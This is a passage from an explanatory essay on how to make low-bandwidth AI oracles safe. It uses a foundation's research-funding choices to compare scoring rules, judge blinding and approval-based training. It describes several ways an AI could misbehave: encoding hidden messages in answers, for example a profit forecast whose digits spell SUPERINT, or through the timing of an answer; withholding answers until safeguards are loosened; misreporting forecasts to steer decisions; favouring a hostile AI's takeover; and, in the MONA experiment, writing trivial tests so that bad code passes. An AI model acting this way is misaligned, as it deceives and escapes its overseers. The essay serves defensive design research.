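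Somebody has to make the quantilizer choose at random, because a system that maximises its reward has no reason to. Drawing ten proposals by lot avoids this problem, since the draw doesn't depend on how the system behaves. One entrant in *Contest* wanted the oracle itself to give a similar guarantee, by proving that no permitted answer was more than *c* times as likely as under a fixed default distribution. Each doubling of *c* would make the oracle's task easier and give it one more bit of influence.

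MIRI also warns that the protection depends heavily on the base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where small risks add up. For example, a 1% risk in each of fifty funding rounds comes to nearly 40% overall.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to systems that sometimes observe a false reward. If at most 0.1% of the situations a system can reach show a false reward, and the system picks at random among those that look good, it falls short of the best possible result by at most about 0.06 on average, where the maximum reward is 1. The paper also warns against assuming that false rewards occur at random. In its examples, they occur in exactly the situations the system prefers. Likewise, a reward-maximising answerer would choose a harmful proposal with an inflated grade first.

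*How to safely use an optimizer* turns the random draw into a general method for using an untrusted oracle. As an invented example, suppose a question has 100,000 satisfactory answers, 5 of which are dangerous, and a random rule permits one answer in 5,000. About 20 satisfactory answers remain, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is at most 5 in 5,000, or 0.1%.

The calculation works only if dangerous answers are rare. Gwern, a commenter, objected that they may be common. His example is a plan for curing cancer that leaves a database with its default password, a common mistake, and so lets outsiders copy the oracle. The post's author replied that ordinary security measures would prevent this, and that it is still very useful to stop the oracle from choosing dangerous answers on purpose. That seems right, but a random draw can't remove a fault that nearly every option shares.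 If all forty proposals would store patients' records on an unprotected server, someone has to notice the fault and have the proposals rewritten.

### From yes or no to the whole Earth

The shortest useful list has two items. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that may only answer yes or no to a single question, and they think it highly unlikely that either word would lead to its release. Entries in *Contest* ranged from that size to lists too long for anyone to read. One entry asked whether an earthquake of a given strength would hit a given area within a given time. Armstrong's own sample entries included a list of a thousand companies and a list of his friends. The oracle would name the friend most likely to surprise him that fortnight. He estimated the oracle's power with the list of friends at about three bits, which corresponds to eight friends.

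Wei_Dai, who won prizes for both kinds of oracle, submitted much larger lists. In "Bug Finder", an answer is a location in a program and a type of bug, and experts search that location for that bug. In "Pre-Crime 2", an answer is a pair of coordinates on Earth and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history, and the aim is to find evidence of the most serious crime that anyone is planning or committing. If the coordinates refer to squares a hundred metres across, there are about 51 billion squares. In "Evacuation!", an answer is any set of neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. With twenty neighbourhoods, there are more than a million possible sets.

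Since nobody can read lists like these, the designer needs a general argument that covers every item. Bug Finder has a fairly good one. Whatever the answerer returns, some experts look for one type of bug in one place, and the worst likely outcome is that they waste their time. A commenter suggested first narrowing the search with existing fault-finding software. Pre-Crime 2 is much worse, because every answer sends investigators to search somebody's property, and a system with bad aims could choose anyone's, including a judge's. In Evacuation!, each neighbourhood might be safe to empty by itself, but one of the million sets of neighbourhoods is the entire city. Planners could avoid this by writing twenty evacuation plans for the answerer to choose from.

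Another entrant suggested having the oracle rank a million experiments, which would be an enormous message if people read all of it. A program would delete most of the ranking, keeping only the top ten names, in random order, and the oracle's highest and lowest choices among three experiments the program picked at random. Even so, the ten names could carry about 178 bits, as much as a message of 37 letters and spaces. Every name on the list might be harmless, but there are far too many combinations of ten for anyone to check.

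Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider limiting the length of the answer instead of writing out a list. The designer estimates the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permits only shorter ones. A five-bit limit allows 32 possible messages, few enough for people to read them all, but a forty-bit limit allows about a trillion, so safety depends entirely on the estimate. One contest entrant proposed asking the oracle how few bits it would need to inflict serious harm, but an oracle with harmful goals would have a strong incentive to give too high a number.

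### A profit forecast that spells a word

An answer that is only one number can still convey a lot, as another of Armstrong's examples from 2019 shows. The owner of a company that makes about a hundred thousand a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the forecast is zero, the owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster, gives up and closes the company, so the forecast comes true. If the forecast is ten million, the owner looks for the one project that could possibly earn that much, cancels everything else and puts all the money into it, and the extra money may make the project succeed.

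The AI could also forecast a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which are the positions in the alphabet of the letters in SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then arranges for the company to make exactly that profit. A capable enough AI could arrive at this forecast without wanting a superintelligence, by searching for forecasts that will come true once people have read them.

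Armstrong expects most real forecasts to change behaviour only a little. The exceptions are forecasts that suggest a new course of action, such as those of ten million and £192 billion. A forecast of up to £200 billion, to the nearest penny, has 20 trillion possible values. That is about 44 bits, enough to encode nine letters, so such a range isn't a short list, even though each item is only a number.

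A designer who needs a profit forecast can offer a few bands instead of an exact figure, such as "a loss" or "a profit of up to £50,000". None of these bands spells out a message, but an owner who sees "a loss" might still close the company, so the designer also has to consider what people would do after reading each option.

### Wording, order and the blank answer

People should write the options. If the AI that chooses among the proposals also drafts them, it can put a persuasive paragraph in one and then return that proposal's number. The same could happen if applicants use that AI to help with their drafts. Applicants also want to win, so they may write whatever they think the AI will pick. The foundation's staff can reduce both problems by rewriting each proposal in a standard form and having someone who didn't write any of them check them for possible harm.

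The wording and order of the answers have to be final before the system runs, so that it returns only a number and cannot affect what that number means. It is best to assign the numbers at random. Staff should also shuffle them between training questions, which would expose a system that had learned to return the same position for every question. The models in the rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment mostly did this with A and B.

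A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that an oracle may also choose when to answer. If the foundation's answerer could reply at any second within an hour, the timing could carry nearly 12 bits, more than twice as much as the choice among forty proposals. A simple program can prevent this by holding every answer until a set time.

The designer also has to decide whether to include a blank answer. Without one, the system must recommend something even when every option is bad. With one, the designer has to decide what the blank earns. The earthquake entry in *Contest* has a neat solution. The oracle gets nothing for saying no or for failing to answer, loses 1 for a false alarm, and gets 1/*t* − 1 for a correct yes, where *t* is a threshold that people set. If the oracle thinks an earthquake has probability *r*, the expected reward for saying yes is

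*r*(1/*t* − 1) − (1 − *r*) = *r*/*t* − 1

This is positive only when *r* is greater than *t*. If people want a warning whenever the probability is above 10%, they set *t* to 0.1, and a correct yes earns 9.

A blank is still an answer, though, and has to pass the same test as the others. The same commenter under *How to safely use an optimizer* notes that an oracle which can decline to answer sends one bit with every question through its choice of which ones to answer. The post also warns that a deceptive oracle could withhold a good answer until people relax the rules enough to permit a dangerous one. The foundation should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after a blank, such as fund nothing that year, and shouldn't respond by adding riskier proposals and asking again.

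### Options that affect the scoring

In Wei_Dai's most general entry, "Consequentialist", people write a list of possible actions and ask the oracle which would have the best consequences. They carry out the action it picks. Judges later decide how good the consequences were, and their verdict is the reward. Wei_Dai remarked that this design more or less covers all of their other low-bandwidth entries. The foundation's answerer is also an example of this design.

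cousin_it's reply in *Contest* describes an oracle that lets a hostile AI win because the winner will give the oracle the maximum reward. Reading the answer list carefully might not prevent this, because every action on it could be harmless in itself. The danger would come from what the chosen action failed to stop.

Suppose the action that stops the hostile AI would earn a reward of 0.80. A rival action would earn 0.79 if the hostile AI failed anyway, and 1 if it won. If *h* is the chance that the hostile AI wins when people take the rival action, that action's expected reward is 0.79(1 − *h*) + *h*, which exceeds 0.80 once *h* is above about 5%. When two actions look almost equally good to the judges, even a small chance of a hostile takeover can change which one has the higher expected reward.

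The argument assumes that the hostile AI would reward the oracle after winning, though it might have no reason to once the oracle has answered. cousin_it called this risk a milder version of the one posed by oracles that can write long messages, which a future hostile AI might use to send instructions back to the present. An oracle limited to a list can't pass on instructions, but it can steer people away from the one action that would have helped. The safest course is for people to decide for themselves when the options differ in who is likely to control the scoring.

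The same rule applies to more ordinary influence. The foundation should remove any project that the judges would use, or whose staff they would deal with, and decide on those projects without the answerer. So it removes the research digest. The lead test then scores 7 and the fisheries theory 8, so the answerer picks the theory, and the foundation loses one point of merit instead of two. The theory's 2 extra points come from an endorsement effect, which editing the list cannot remove.

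## Choosing what to pay for: results, comparisons or accurate forecasts

The fisheries theory's two extra points do harm only through the formula that turns the panel's verdict into a reward, and some formulas give those points less weight. The formula also determines how many projects the foundation has to pay for.

### A grade for the pick alone

The simplest reward is the panel's grade for the chosen project, and the foundation has used it so far. It requires running only that project.

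A lenient panel that adds a point to every project's score doesn't change which pick is best, but it can distort training, because developers reinforce behaviour according to rewards from many episodes. A mediocre pick in a lenient year can get a higher reward than a good pick in a strict year. These differences average out eventually, but slowly if each episode takes a year.

The panel's generosity in grading affects which answer is picked when the pick itself causes that generosity. Suppose picking one proposal would win the foundation a prize, and the panel would then be so proud that it added a point to everything it graded that year. The answerer could gain that point by picking that proposal.

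### Ranking the whole list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for picking shares avoids both problems, because it depends only on the order in which the options finish. If the list has *n* options and the pick comes in place *r*, the reward is

(*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

On a list of forty, each place is worth 1/39, or about 0.026. Adding a point to every grade doesn't change the order, so the reward stays the same.

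The formula suits shares because the market prices every company whether or not anybody acts on the answer, but research projects have no results until somebody funds them. To rank forty projects by their results, the foundation would have to fund all forty, and it would then have little need for an answerer to choose among them.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the results are. Suppose a list has two proposals, a steady one that always gets 5 out of 10 and an ambitious one that gets 10 with probability 0.4 and 3 otherwise. The ambitious one averages 5.8 but finishes second 60% of the time, so an answerer that maximises its rank reward will pick the steady one.

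### One random rival

For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest paying for both the project the oracle picked and another drawn at random from the rest of the list. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its pick did than the random one, and they allow that assessment to be entirely subjective.

In the simplest version, the answerer gets 1 if the panel prefers the pick and 0 if it prefers the rival. Judges are consistent if they apply one fixed ranking of the whole list to any two projects they see. With consistent judges, a pick in place *r* beats *n* − *r* of the other *n* − 1 projects, and each of those is equally likely to be the rival. The chance of winning is therefore (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which equals the rank reward. For example, the fifth-best of forty projects beats 35 of the other 39, so it wins about 90% of the time. The result also holds with ties if each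 side gets half a point.

An answerer that maximises its expected reward therefore has the same incentive as under full ranking, and the foundation pays for two projects instead of forty. But with only two projects to compare, a single win is weak evidence of whether the pick was fifth-best or tenth-best, since the tenth-best project also wins 77% of the time. Developers would need about 65 episodes of each for the difference between the two win rates to reach twice its standard error.

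The rival has to be drawn after the answer is given. If the answerer knew that the rival was one of the weakest projects on the list, it could earn the full reward by picking anything better, and would have no reason to look for the best.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's wording, "how much better", suggests a reward equal to the difference between the two grades. The ambitious proposal then earns the higher expected reward, because it beats the steady one by 0.8 on average. However, judges have to say how much better one proposal is as well as which one is better.

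### What a comparison cancels

If the panel adds a point to every project, the difference between the two scores stays the same. Using the difference also removes the gain from the proposal that wins the foundation a prize. But if the panel scores a project higher because the AI picked it, its rival doesn't get the extra points, so they remain in the difference.

The original three projects show how much remains. When the AI endorses a different project, the lead test gets 7, the digest 8 and the theory 6.

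| Pick | Merit | Grade as the pick | Chance of beating a random rival | Average lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead test | 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Research digest | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fisheries theory | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Every formula puts the digest first and the lead test last, in reverse order of merit.

Comparison does reduce the weight of an endorsement when the list is very short. Let *x*(*o*) be the grade that option *o* would get as a rival, *e*(*o*) the points it gains from being the pick, and *x̄* the average of *x* over the whole list. The average lead over a random rival is

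*n*/(*n* − 1) × (*x*(*o*) − *x̄*) + *e*(*o*)

With two options, the first term counts double. Once the digest is off the list, whichever option the answerer picks comes out ahead by 1 (7 − 6 for the lead test, 8 − 7 for the theory), so the answerer is indifferent. Under a plain grade, it would have chosen the theory. With forty options the multiplier is only 1.026, so the endorsement has almost its full effect.

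Unlike a grade, a comparison can also reward the answerer for picking a project that harms its rival, such as one that hires away the other team's chemists. If the project can harm only one of the other 39, the harm raises its chance of winning by at most 1/39, because that team has only a 1 in 39 chance of being the rival. A project that damages the whole field could gain far more, so the foundation should look for such projects when it checks the list.

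### Paying for accuracy

A system rewarded only for accurate forecasts gains nothing directly from a project's success. The foundation could ask it how likely each project is to succeed, fund the one it rates most likely, and reward it for the accuracy of that project's forecast. The other forecasts would also give the foundation some information about the projects it turned down.

Such payments rely on a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects the highest reward when it reports what it believes. A common one is the squared error with a minus sign. Let *F* be 1 if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is *p* and the system reports *q*, its expected score is

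E[−(*F* − *q*)²] = −(*p* − *q*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is 0 when the forecast is honest and negative otherwise. The second depends on how uncertain the event itself is. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather can't change that term. But here the forecasts decide which project the foundation funds, so the system can choose which uncertainty it faces.

Suppose the foundation is choosing between a vaccine with a 60% chance of success and a battery with a 5% chance. If the system reports both numbers honestly, the foundation funds the vaccine and the expected score is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If the system instead gives the vaccine a 1% chance, the foundation funds the battery and the expected score is −0.05 × 0.95 = −0.0475. The system scores higher by steering the foundation to a project that will almost certainly fail. Nobody discovers the lie, because the foundation never funds the vaccine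 and the forecast for the battery was honest.

A different proper scoring rule doesn't help much. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example in which the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster earns −0.69 on average, while one who understates the better action's chance as 20% earns −0.56.

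The example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can make the forecaster reveal which action is best. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so an honest forecaster expects the same score for a 5% chance of success as for a 95% chance. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) show that for a broad family of truthful rewards, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of its belief, meaning that the graph never bulges upward. A strictly convex curve that is symmetric about 50% has its lowest point there, so the forecaster expects a higher score from a near-certain failure than from a coin toss.

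### Telling the forecaster which outcome is good

An asymmetric formula can avoid this problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that −(*F* − *q*)² equals 2*qF* − *q*² minus *F*². An oracle can't influence *F*² if nobody reads its forecast, so the two formulas then give it identical incentives. The incentives differ when the forecasts decide what the foundation funds. Under 2*qF* − *q*², an honest forecaster's expected score is *p*², which is 0.36 for the vaccine and 0.0025 for the battery, so it now scores higher on average if the foundation funds the vaccine.

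This works because the formula pays more when the project succeeds. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every formula which reliably draws out both the best recommendation and an honest forecast of its value works as if the decision maker gave or sold the adviser shares in the result. Under 2*qF* − *q*², an adviser that forecasts 0.6 buys 1.2 shares for a total of 0.36, and each share pays 1 if the project succeeds. The price rises with each purchase, and the adviser stops when the next share would cost what it expects a share to be worth, in this case 0.6, so the number of shares it buys reveals its forecast.

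These formulas can reveal only the average value of the recommended option. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such formula can also strictly reward the adviser for revealing how much the result might vary, or how likely a particular disaster is. Any extra reward for this information would push the adviser towards options that are easy to predict. In their example, the best option has several equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. If there are ten equally likely outcomes, a version of the squared-error score with a maximum of 1 gives an honest forecaster 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

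The paper also covers the case of several advisers whose private information could be almost anything. In that case, none of them can be allowed to profit when the project fails. So a foundation that hired a second AI to find faults in the first AI's pick could not safely pay it for betting against the project.

### Why results reward influence

The simplest of these payments is a fixed share of the result. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and offers a single expert a percentage of the profit. The expert recommends whichever investment they expect to be more profitable, so the company can follow the advice. Rewarding the answerer with its grade works the same way, with grades in place of profits.

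The company wants profits, and its adviser can raise its own income only by raising them. The foundation wants good research, but its panel's grade is only evidence of that. An answerer with a share in the grade gains just as much when the panel overrates a project as when the project is better. Hudson objects that paying advisers by results can fail when an outcome changes the decision maker's values or ability to report honestly. The digest is an example of the first, and a project that let somebody take over the grading would be an example of the second.

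Rewarding accurate forecasts of the grade doesn't solve this. Suppose the system accurately forecasts the panel's grades for all three projects. It has told the truth and gained nothing by favouring the digest, but the foundation will still fund the digest because it chooses the project with the highest forecast. The digest's influence on the panel now affects the decision through that rule. To benefit from honest forecasts, the foundation has to ask for forecasts of something the project can't easily sway, such as the lead test's error rate at an independent laboratory.

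### Carrying out every option sometimes

Chen and colleagues offer a remedy that keeps ordinary, symmetric scoring rules. The decision maker takes each option with a probability above zero, then divides the score by the probability of the option it took. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant is unlikely to mark. But if every question has a chance of being marked, and those less likely to be marked carry proportionally more weight, a student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked them all.

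Suppose the foundation usually funds the project with the best forecast, but in 10% of episodes tosses a coin between the vaccine and the battery. The favoured project then has a 95% chance of funding and the other has 5%. The foundation divides the first project's score by 0.95 and the second's by 0.05, which multiplies it by 20. If the forecasts are honest, the expected score is

0.95 × (−0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (−0.0475/0.05) = −0.2875

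The probabilities cancel, so the system's expected reward is −0.2875 whichever project its forecasts favour. It can no longer gain by steering the foundation to the battery. If it gives the vaccine a 1% chance, its expected reward falls by 0.59², or about 0.35.

The average comes out right, but individual scores vary widely. If the foundation could fund both projects and add up their unweighted scores, the total would have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.22. With the weights, the standard deviation is 0.90, so the variance is about 17 times as large. Nearly all of that variance comes from the one episode in 400, on average, in which the coin sends the money to the battery, the battery works, and the system scores −18.05 for an honest forecast. A developer with a few dozen episodes would probably never see this, and one who capped extreme scores to steady the training would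 undo the correction.

The problem gets worse with longer lists. If the foundation picked at random from forty projects in 10% of episodes, each unfavoured project would have a 0.25% chance of funding, and its score would carry a weight of 400.

Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, apart from rare exceptions when there is only one expert. They acknowledge that the decision maker may therefore take the worst option. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know their exact probability of choosing each option. Hudson's first objection is less serious if the foundation has already kept intolerable proposals off its list.

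### Two forecasters with opposed rewards

In Hudson's own solution, two or more systems forecast every option, and each one's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero, and no random choice is needed. If one forecaster steers the foundation to the easily predicted battery, every forecaster's accuracy score improves by the same amount, so its own reward does not rise.

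In the version with the clearest proof, the foundation judges each project by the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose two forecasters both give the vaccine a 1% chance, so the foundation funds the battery and each earns 0. If one of them told the truth instead, the foundation would fund the vaccine and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.59², or about 0.35. If one gave the battery a 90% chance to promote it, the foundation would fund the battery and that forecaster would lose 0.85², or about 0.72, to an honest rival.

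Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters all know the true probabilities, the best option is chosen in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. He also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

He tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight actions and eight outcomes. In ordinary training, the model could learn from how its forecasts affected the user's choice, and it learned to influence that choice. It became more accurate about the actions that users took but less accurate about actions overall, and the benefit to users stopped growing. With zero-sum scores, the benefit kept growing. Zero-sum training also removed influence that a model had already learned, and it did so faster and more thoroughly than training in which forecasts had no effect on the choice when the two forecasts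 differed slightly.

The proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information and that each is willing to gain at the other's expense. If two copies of one system chose as a team, their scores would add up to zero whatever they said, so the scores would give the team no reason to either lie or tell the truth.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

So far the forecasts have affected only the foundation's choice of project. If people read the forecasts, they may also change how well the chosen project does. Suppose that donors give more to the vaccine when its forecast is higher, so that every extra ten points in the forecast add five points to its real chance of success. A forecast of 60% leaves the chance at 60%, so it is accurate, and its expected squared-error score is −0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance to 80%, so it is 20 points too high, but its expected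 score is −0.2, the highest available.

The error shrinks quickly as the forecast's influence on the outcome falls. If raising the forecast by ten points raised the real chance by only two, the best-scoring forecast would be about 63% and the real chance about 61%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the example is typical. When a forecast can affect its outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never exactly honest. For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecast's error as small as desired. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability, and the same error might cost millions near 67% and only cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the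 error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart.

The foundation can avoid most of this by having a program read the forecasts and pass on only the number of the winning project. It should do so anyway, because forty forecasts, each given to the nearest per cent, could carry about 266 bits of information, and a system that can send that much is no longer choosing from a short list. People still see which project won, so donors may react to the choice.

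### Who writes the answer key

All of these formulas depend on a verdict about what happened, so an adviser that can influence the verdict can defeat any of them. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes a separation called settlement factorization. An adviser's report may influence the decision, but it may affect the verdict that determines the adviser's pay only through that decision.

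Della Penna then works out how much an imperfect separation weakens the incentive to give honest advice. Let *L* be the range of possible payments, and let *ε* be the largest difference, for any event, between its probability under the actual verdict and under a reference verdict that the institution has committed to. The extra payment that honest advice earns over dishonest advice then falls by at most 2*Lε*, and he gives a case in which it falls by exactly that much.

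For the foundation, a natural reference is the panel abroad, which would give the digest 5 instead of 9. A gap of 4 points on a scale of 10 means that *ε* is at least 0.4, so the possible loss is at least 2 × 10 × 0.4 = 8 points. The lead test's merit is only 1 point higher than the next-best project's. Larger rewards can't make up for this, because multiplying every reward by a hundred would raise the advantage to 100 points and the possible loss to at least 800.

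Higher stakes do help with a different problem, when an adviser wants a particular project to go ahead. If that wish is worth a fixed amount to the adviser, a large enough reward for good advice will outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead proposes scoring rules that compensate the expert for decisions it dislikes. The compensation has to match what the expert stands to lose, which is hard to estimate for an AI whose goals nobody knows.

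Della Penna suggests random audits to counter a biased verdict. The reference verdict sets the reward in some episodes, chosen by a draw that the adviser can't influence. With the foundation's figures, his guarantee requires audits in more than 87.5% of episodes. That is a worst-case figure, and this example needs fewer. If the panel abroad sets the reward with probability *a*, the lead test earns 7, the digest 9 − 4*a* and the theory 8 − 2*a*, so the lead test earns the most once *a* is above 0.5.

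The audits are only as reliable as the reference. Della Penna's separation allows the decision to affect the verdict, so it would permit a reference panel whose members had also read the digest every morning for a year. Both panels might then give the digest a 9, *ε* would be zero, and the answerer would keep picking it.

### A formula for human judges

For a panel of human judges, the comparison with one random rival is usually the best of these formulas. The judges only have to say which of two projects turned out better, which is easier than using a ten-point scale consistently from year to year. They don't need probabilities, and no single verdict counts twenty times. A funder that hopes for occasional great successes should pay the difference in grades, and one that trusts its judges' rankings more than their grades should pay for wins. If the foundation can afford only one project,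 it has to use a plain grade.

Forecasts are better suited to outcomes that a laboratory or program can check, or to cases where people also want to learn about the options they turn down. Those cases depend less on human judgment, which removes much of the original reason for using an answerer.

The comparison works best alongside the designer's other two precautions. The first is to hide from the panel which of the two projects the AI picked. Without the AI's endorsement, the theory scores 6 and can no longer beat the lead test. The second is to keep the digest off the list, because it would still win with a score of 8. With both precautions in place, the AI earns 1 for picking the lead test and 0 for picking the theory.

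## Protecting the judges: what they know and when they score

So far the foundation's panel has known which project the AI picked, and has graded it after a year. The foundation can instead hide the pick from the judges, which is called blinding, and collect their grades before anyone starts work on a project.

| Precaution | Lead test | Research digest | Fisheries theory | The answerer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
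| None | 7 | 9 | 8 | Digest |
| Blinding | 7 | 8 | 6 | Digest |
| Grading in advance | 7 | 6 | 8 | Theory |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 6 | Lead test |

Blinding the judges lowers the theory's score by two points and the digest's by one. The answerer still picks the digest, because judges who read it every morning will like it whoever chose it. Grading in advance alone removes the three points the digest gains from its year of service. The theory then wins because the AI endorsed it, and a panel that can't follow the mathematics may trust the AI's choice as much before the project as after it. The answerer picks the best project only when both precautions are used.

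The table is slightly simplified. The digest's score of 8 under blinding assumes that judges would enjoy its service just as much without knowing that an AI had recommended it. The last row makes the much bigger assumption that judges can predict from a proposal exactly how good the project will be.

### Hiding the pick among other options

If the foundation funds only one project and everyone knows that an AI chose it, judges can't be blinded to the AI's choice. Blinding requires decoys, which are options that the AI didn't pick but that judges grade in the same way.

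In "Overlooked Comment", an entry in *Contest*, an oracle tries to pick the most underrated comment on LessWrong from a list of every comment there. Readers vote comments up or down, and the total is a comment's karma. Each judge sees the oracle's choice mixed with a few random comments, all unlabeled, and says how much karma each one deserves. The oracle's reward depends on the judges' average for its comment minus the comment's actual karma.

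Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clear correction of a popular mistake has 2 points of karma and the judges think it deserves 30, so the oracle earns 28 for picking it. An obscure remark about logic has 1 point and the judges think it deserves 10, so picking it earns 9. If the judges knew which comment the oracle had chosen, they might raise the correction only to 32, because its value is easy to see, but they might search the obscure remark for hidden meaning and give it 40. The oracle would then earn 30 for the correction and 39 for the remark, so it would do better by picking the remark. Hiding its choice from the judges removes this incentive.

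The decoys' scores don't enter the reward, so they serve only as cover. Each takes a few minutes to read. If the foundation's judges grade after a year, each decoy costs as much as a whole project, although a comparison reward already supplies one decoy, the random rival. If the judges grade in advance, the decoys are only proposals, and the foundation can afford several.

### When judges guess the pick

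Random decoys may not hide the oracle's pick from the judges. Some comments in the *Contest* thread are just "Thanks!" or "Yes." A judge who sees two of those beside a careful paragraph can guess which one the oracle chose. A program could instead draw decoys of about the same length and age as the pick. That wouldn't affect the reward in "Overlooked Comment", where the decoys play no part in it, but a reward that compares the pick with another comment requires that comment to be drawn from the whole list.

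Even judges with no clue at all may give some credit for an endorsement. If they know that the AI picked one of the two projects in front of them, each project has a 50% chance of being the one. Suppose that a judge who thinks there is a probability *q* that the AI picked the theory gives it that share of its two endorsement points. Its score is then

6 + 2*q*

With one decoy and no clues, *q* is 0.5 and the theory scores 7, the same as the lead test. With three decoys, *q* is 0.25 and the theory scores 6.5, so the lead test scores higher. The foundation could also keep the judges from learning that an AI was involved, which would reduce *q* to 0, but that is hard to keep secret for long.

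Clues about which project was picked make the problem worse. If the panel believes that AIs like mathematics, it may be 80% sure that the theory is the pick, and will score it 7.6. The answerer can then gain by choosing projects that look like an AI's choice.

But some correct guesses do little harm when the reward depends only on which project wins. If the AI picks the fifth-best of forty projects, its pick will beat a random rival about 90% of the time, so a judge who always assumes that the better project was the AI's will be right that often. Any extra points for the AI's pick would then go to the project the judge already preferred. Guesses based on a project's style or subject are more worrying. The foundation can check for these by asking people who won't be grading to guess the AI's pick from the titles alone.

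### A ranking that stays hidden until the experiments are over

In the *Contest* entry that ranks a million experiments, the oracle ranks them by how much practical knowledge each would yield. To deal with guessing, a program chooses which ones to run independently of the AI, drawing three at random and announcing them. People carry out the three experiments and independent experts rank the results, all before anyone has seen the oracle's ranking. The oracle gets a positive score only if it put the three in the same order as the experts did, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

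The entrant compares this with a simpler design, in which the oracle names its ten favourites and people test one of them against an experiment from the rest of the list. The people running the two experiments might guess which one the oracle favoured and treat it differently, and the oracle would take that into account when choosing. In the hidden-ranking design, the draw gives no information about the ranking. People may still have a theory about what the oracle likes, but they have no reason to think any of the three is a favourite.

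People could run the three experiments before they switch the oracle on, as long as they keep the results from it. The entrant thinks this would matter if the oracle doubted that people would run them afterwards. It would also guarantee that nothing in the ranking could affect the experiments. But the experiments could still affect the experts. If the digest were one of the three, it would charm them just as before.

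The entry has two serious weaknesses. First, people also receive the names of the oracle's top ten experiments, which is far too much information for a short answer. Second, the reward barely depends on those names. The draw has a 3 in a million chance of including any given experiment, and about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including at least one of the top ten. If a full score is 1, an oracle could fill the top ten with any experiments at all and lose at most 0.00003 in expected reward. A perfect maximiser would still avoid that loss, but developers could never train a system to respond to it.

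With a shorter list, the foundation could fix most of this. The answerer ranks forty proposals, the foundation funds three at random, and a program scores the ranking and reveals only the top name, so the answer is again a choice among forty. But the incentive is weaker than with a random rival. Wrongly ranking the worst project first would reduce the answerer's expected reward by only 7.5%, because the draw includes that project three times in forty, whereas with a random rival the answerer would lose all of it. The foundation also has to pay for three random projects before it can fund the one it wants.

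### Who else should not know the pick

People other than the judges can also affect a grade. If the two teams in a comparison know which of them the AI chose, the chosen team may attract better staff and more donations, while its rival becomes discouraged. The pick then produces better results, so even the panel abroad would give it a higher grade. Some of this benefits the foundation, which wants good research. But the AI would gain just as much from a pick that succeeded only because the rival gave up.

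The teams should therefore not know the pick either, and the foundation should give both of them the same terms. The staff who visit the teams and write the judges' files should also not know it, because they can pass the endorsement on through a warmer report, even to judges who don't know the pick. The simplest arrangement is for a program to keep the answer and release it only after the judges have submitted their grades.

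Hiding the AI's choice from the judges rules out some uses, because the foundation couldn't announce the choice to the press or give the chosen project more money than its rival during the year. If the foundation needs to act on the choice at once and in public, it can hide it only from judges who grade before the announcement.

### Approval before the results

The second precaution is older than the contest. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later won one of the contest's smaller prizes, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, and the overseer rates the action itself rather than its results.

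Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for the sake of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term, so the system chooses each action for the sake of

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

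The system can still follow long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive to prepare a trick that will earn reward later, because that reward isn't part of what it maximises at the time. Farquhar and colleagues call such a trick a multi-step reward hack, meaning an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and has at least two necessary steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

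Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed them, and its code did well on those tests but badly on a hidden set. With MONA, its code did worse on its own tests and better on the hidden ones, although both methods used the same rewards at each step.

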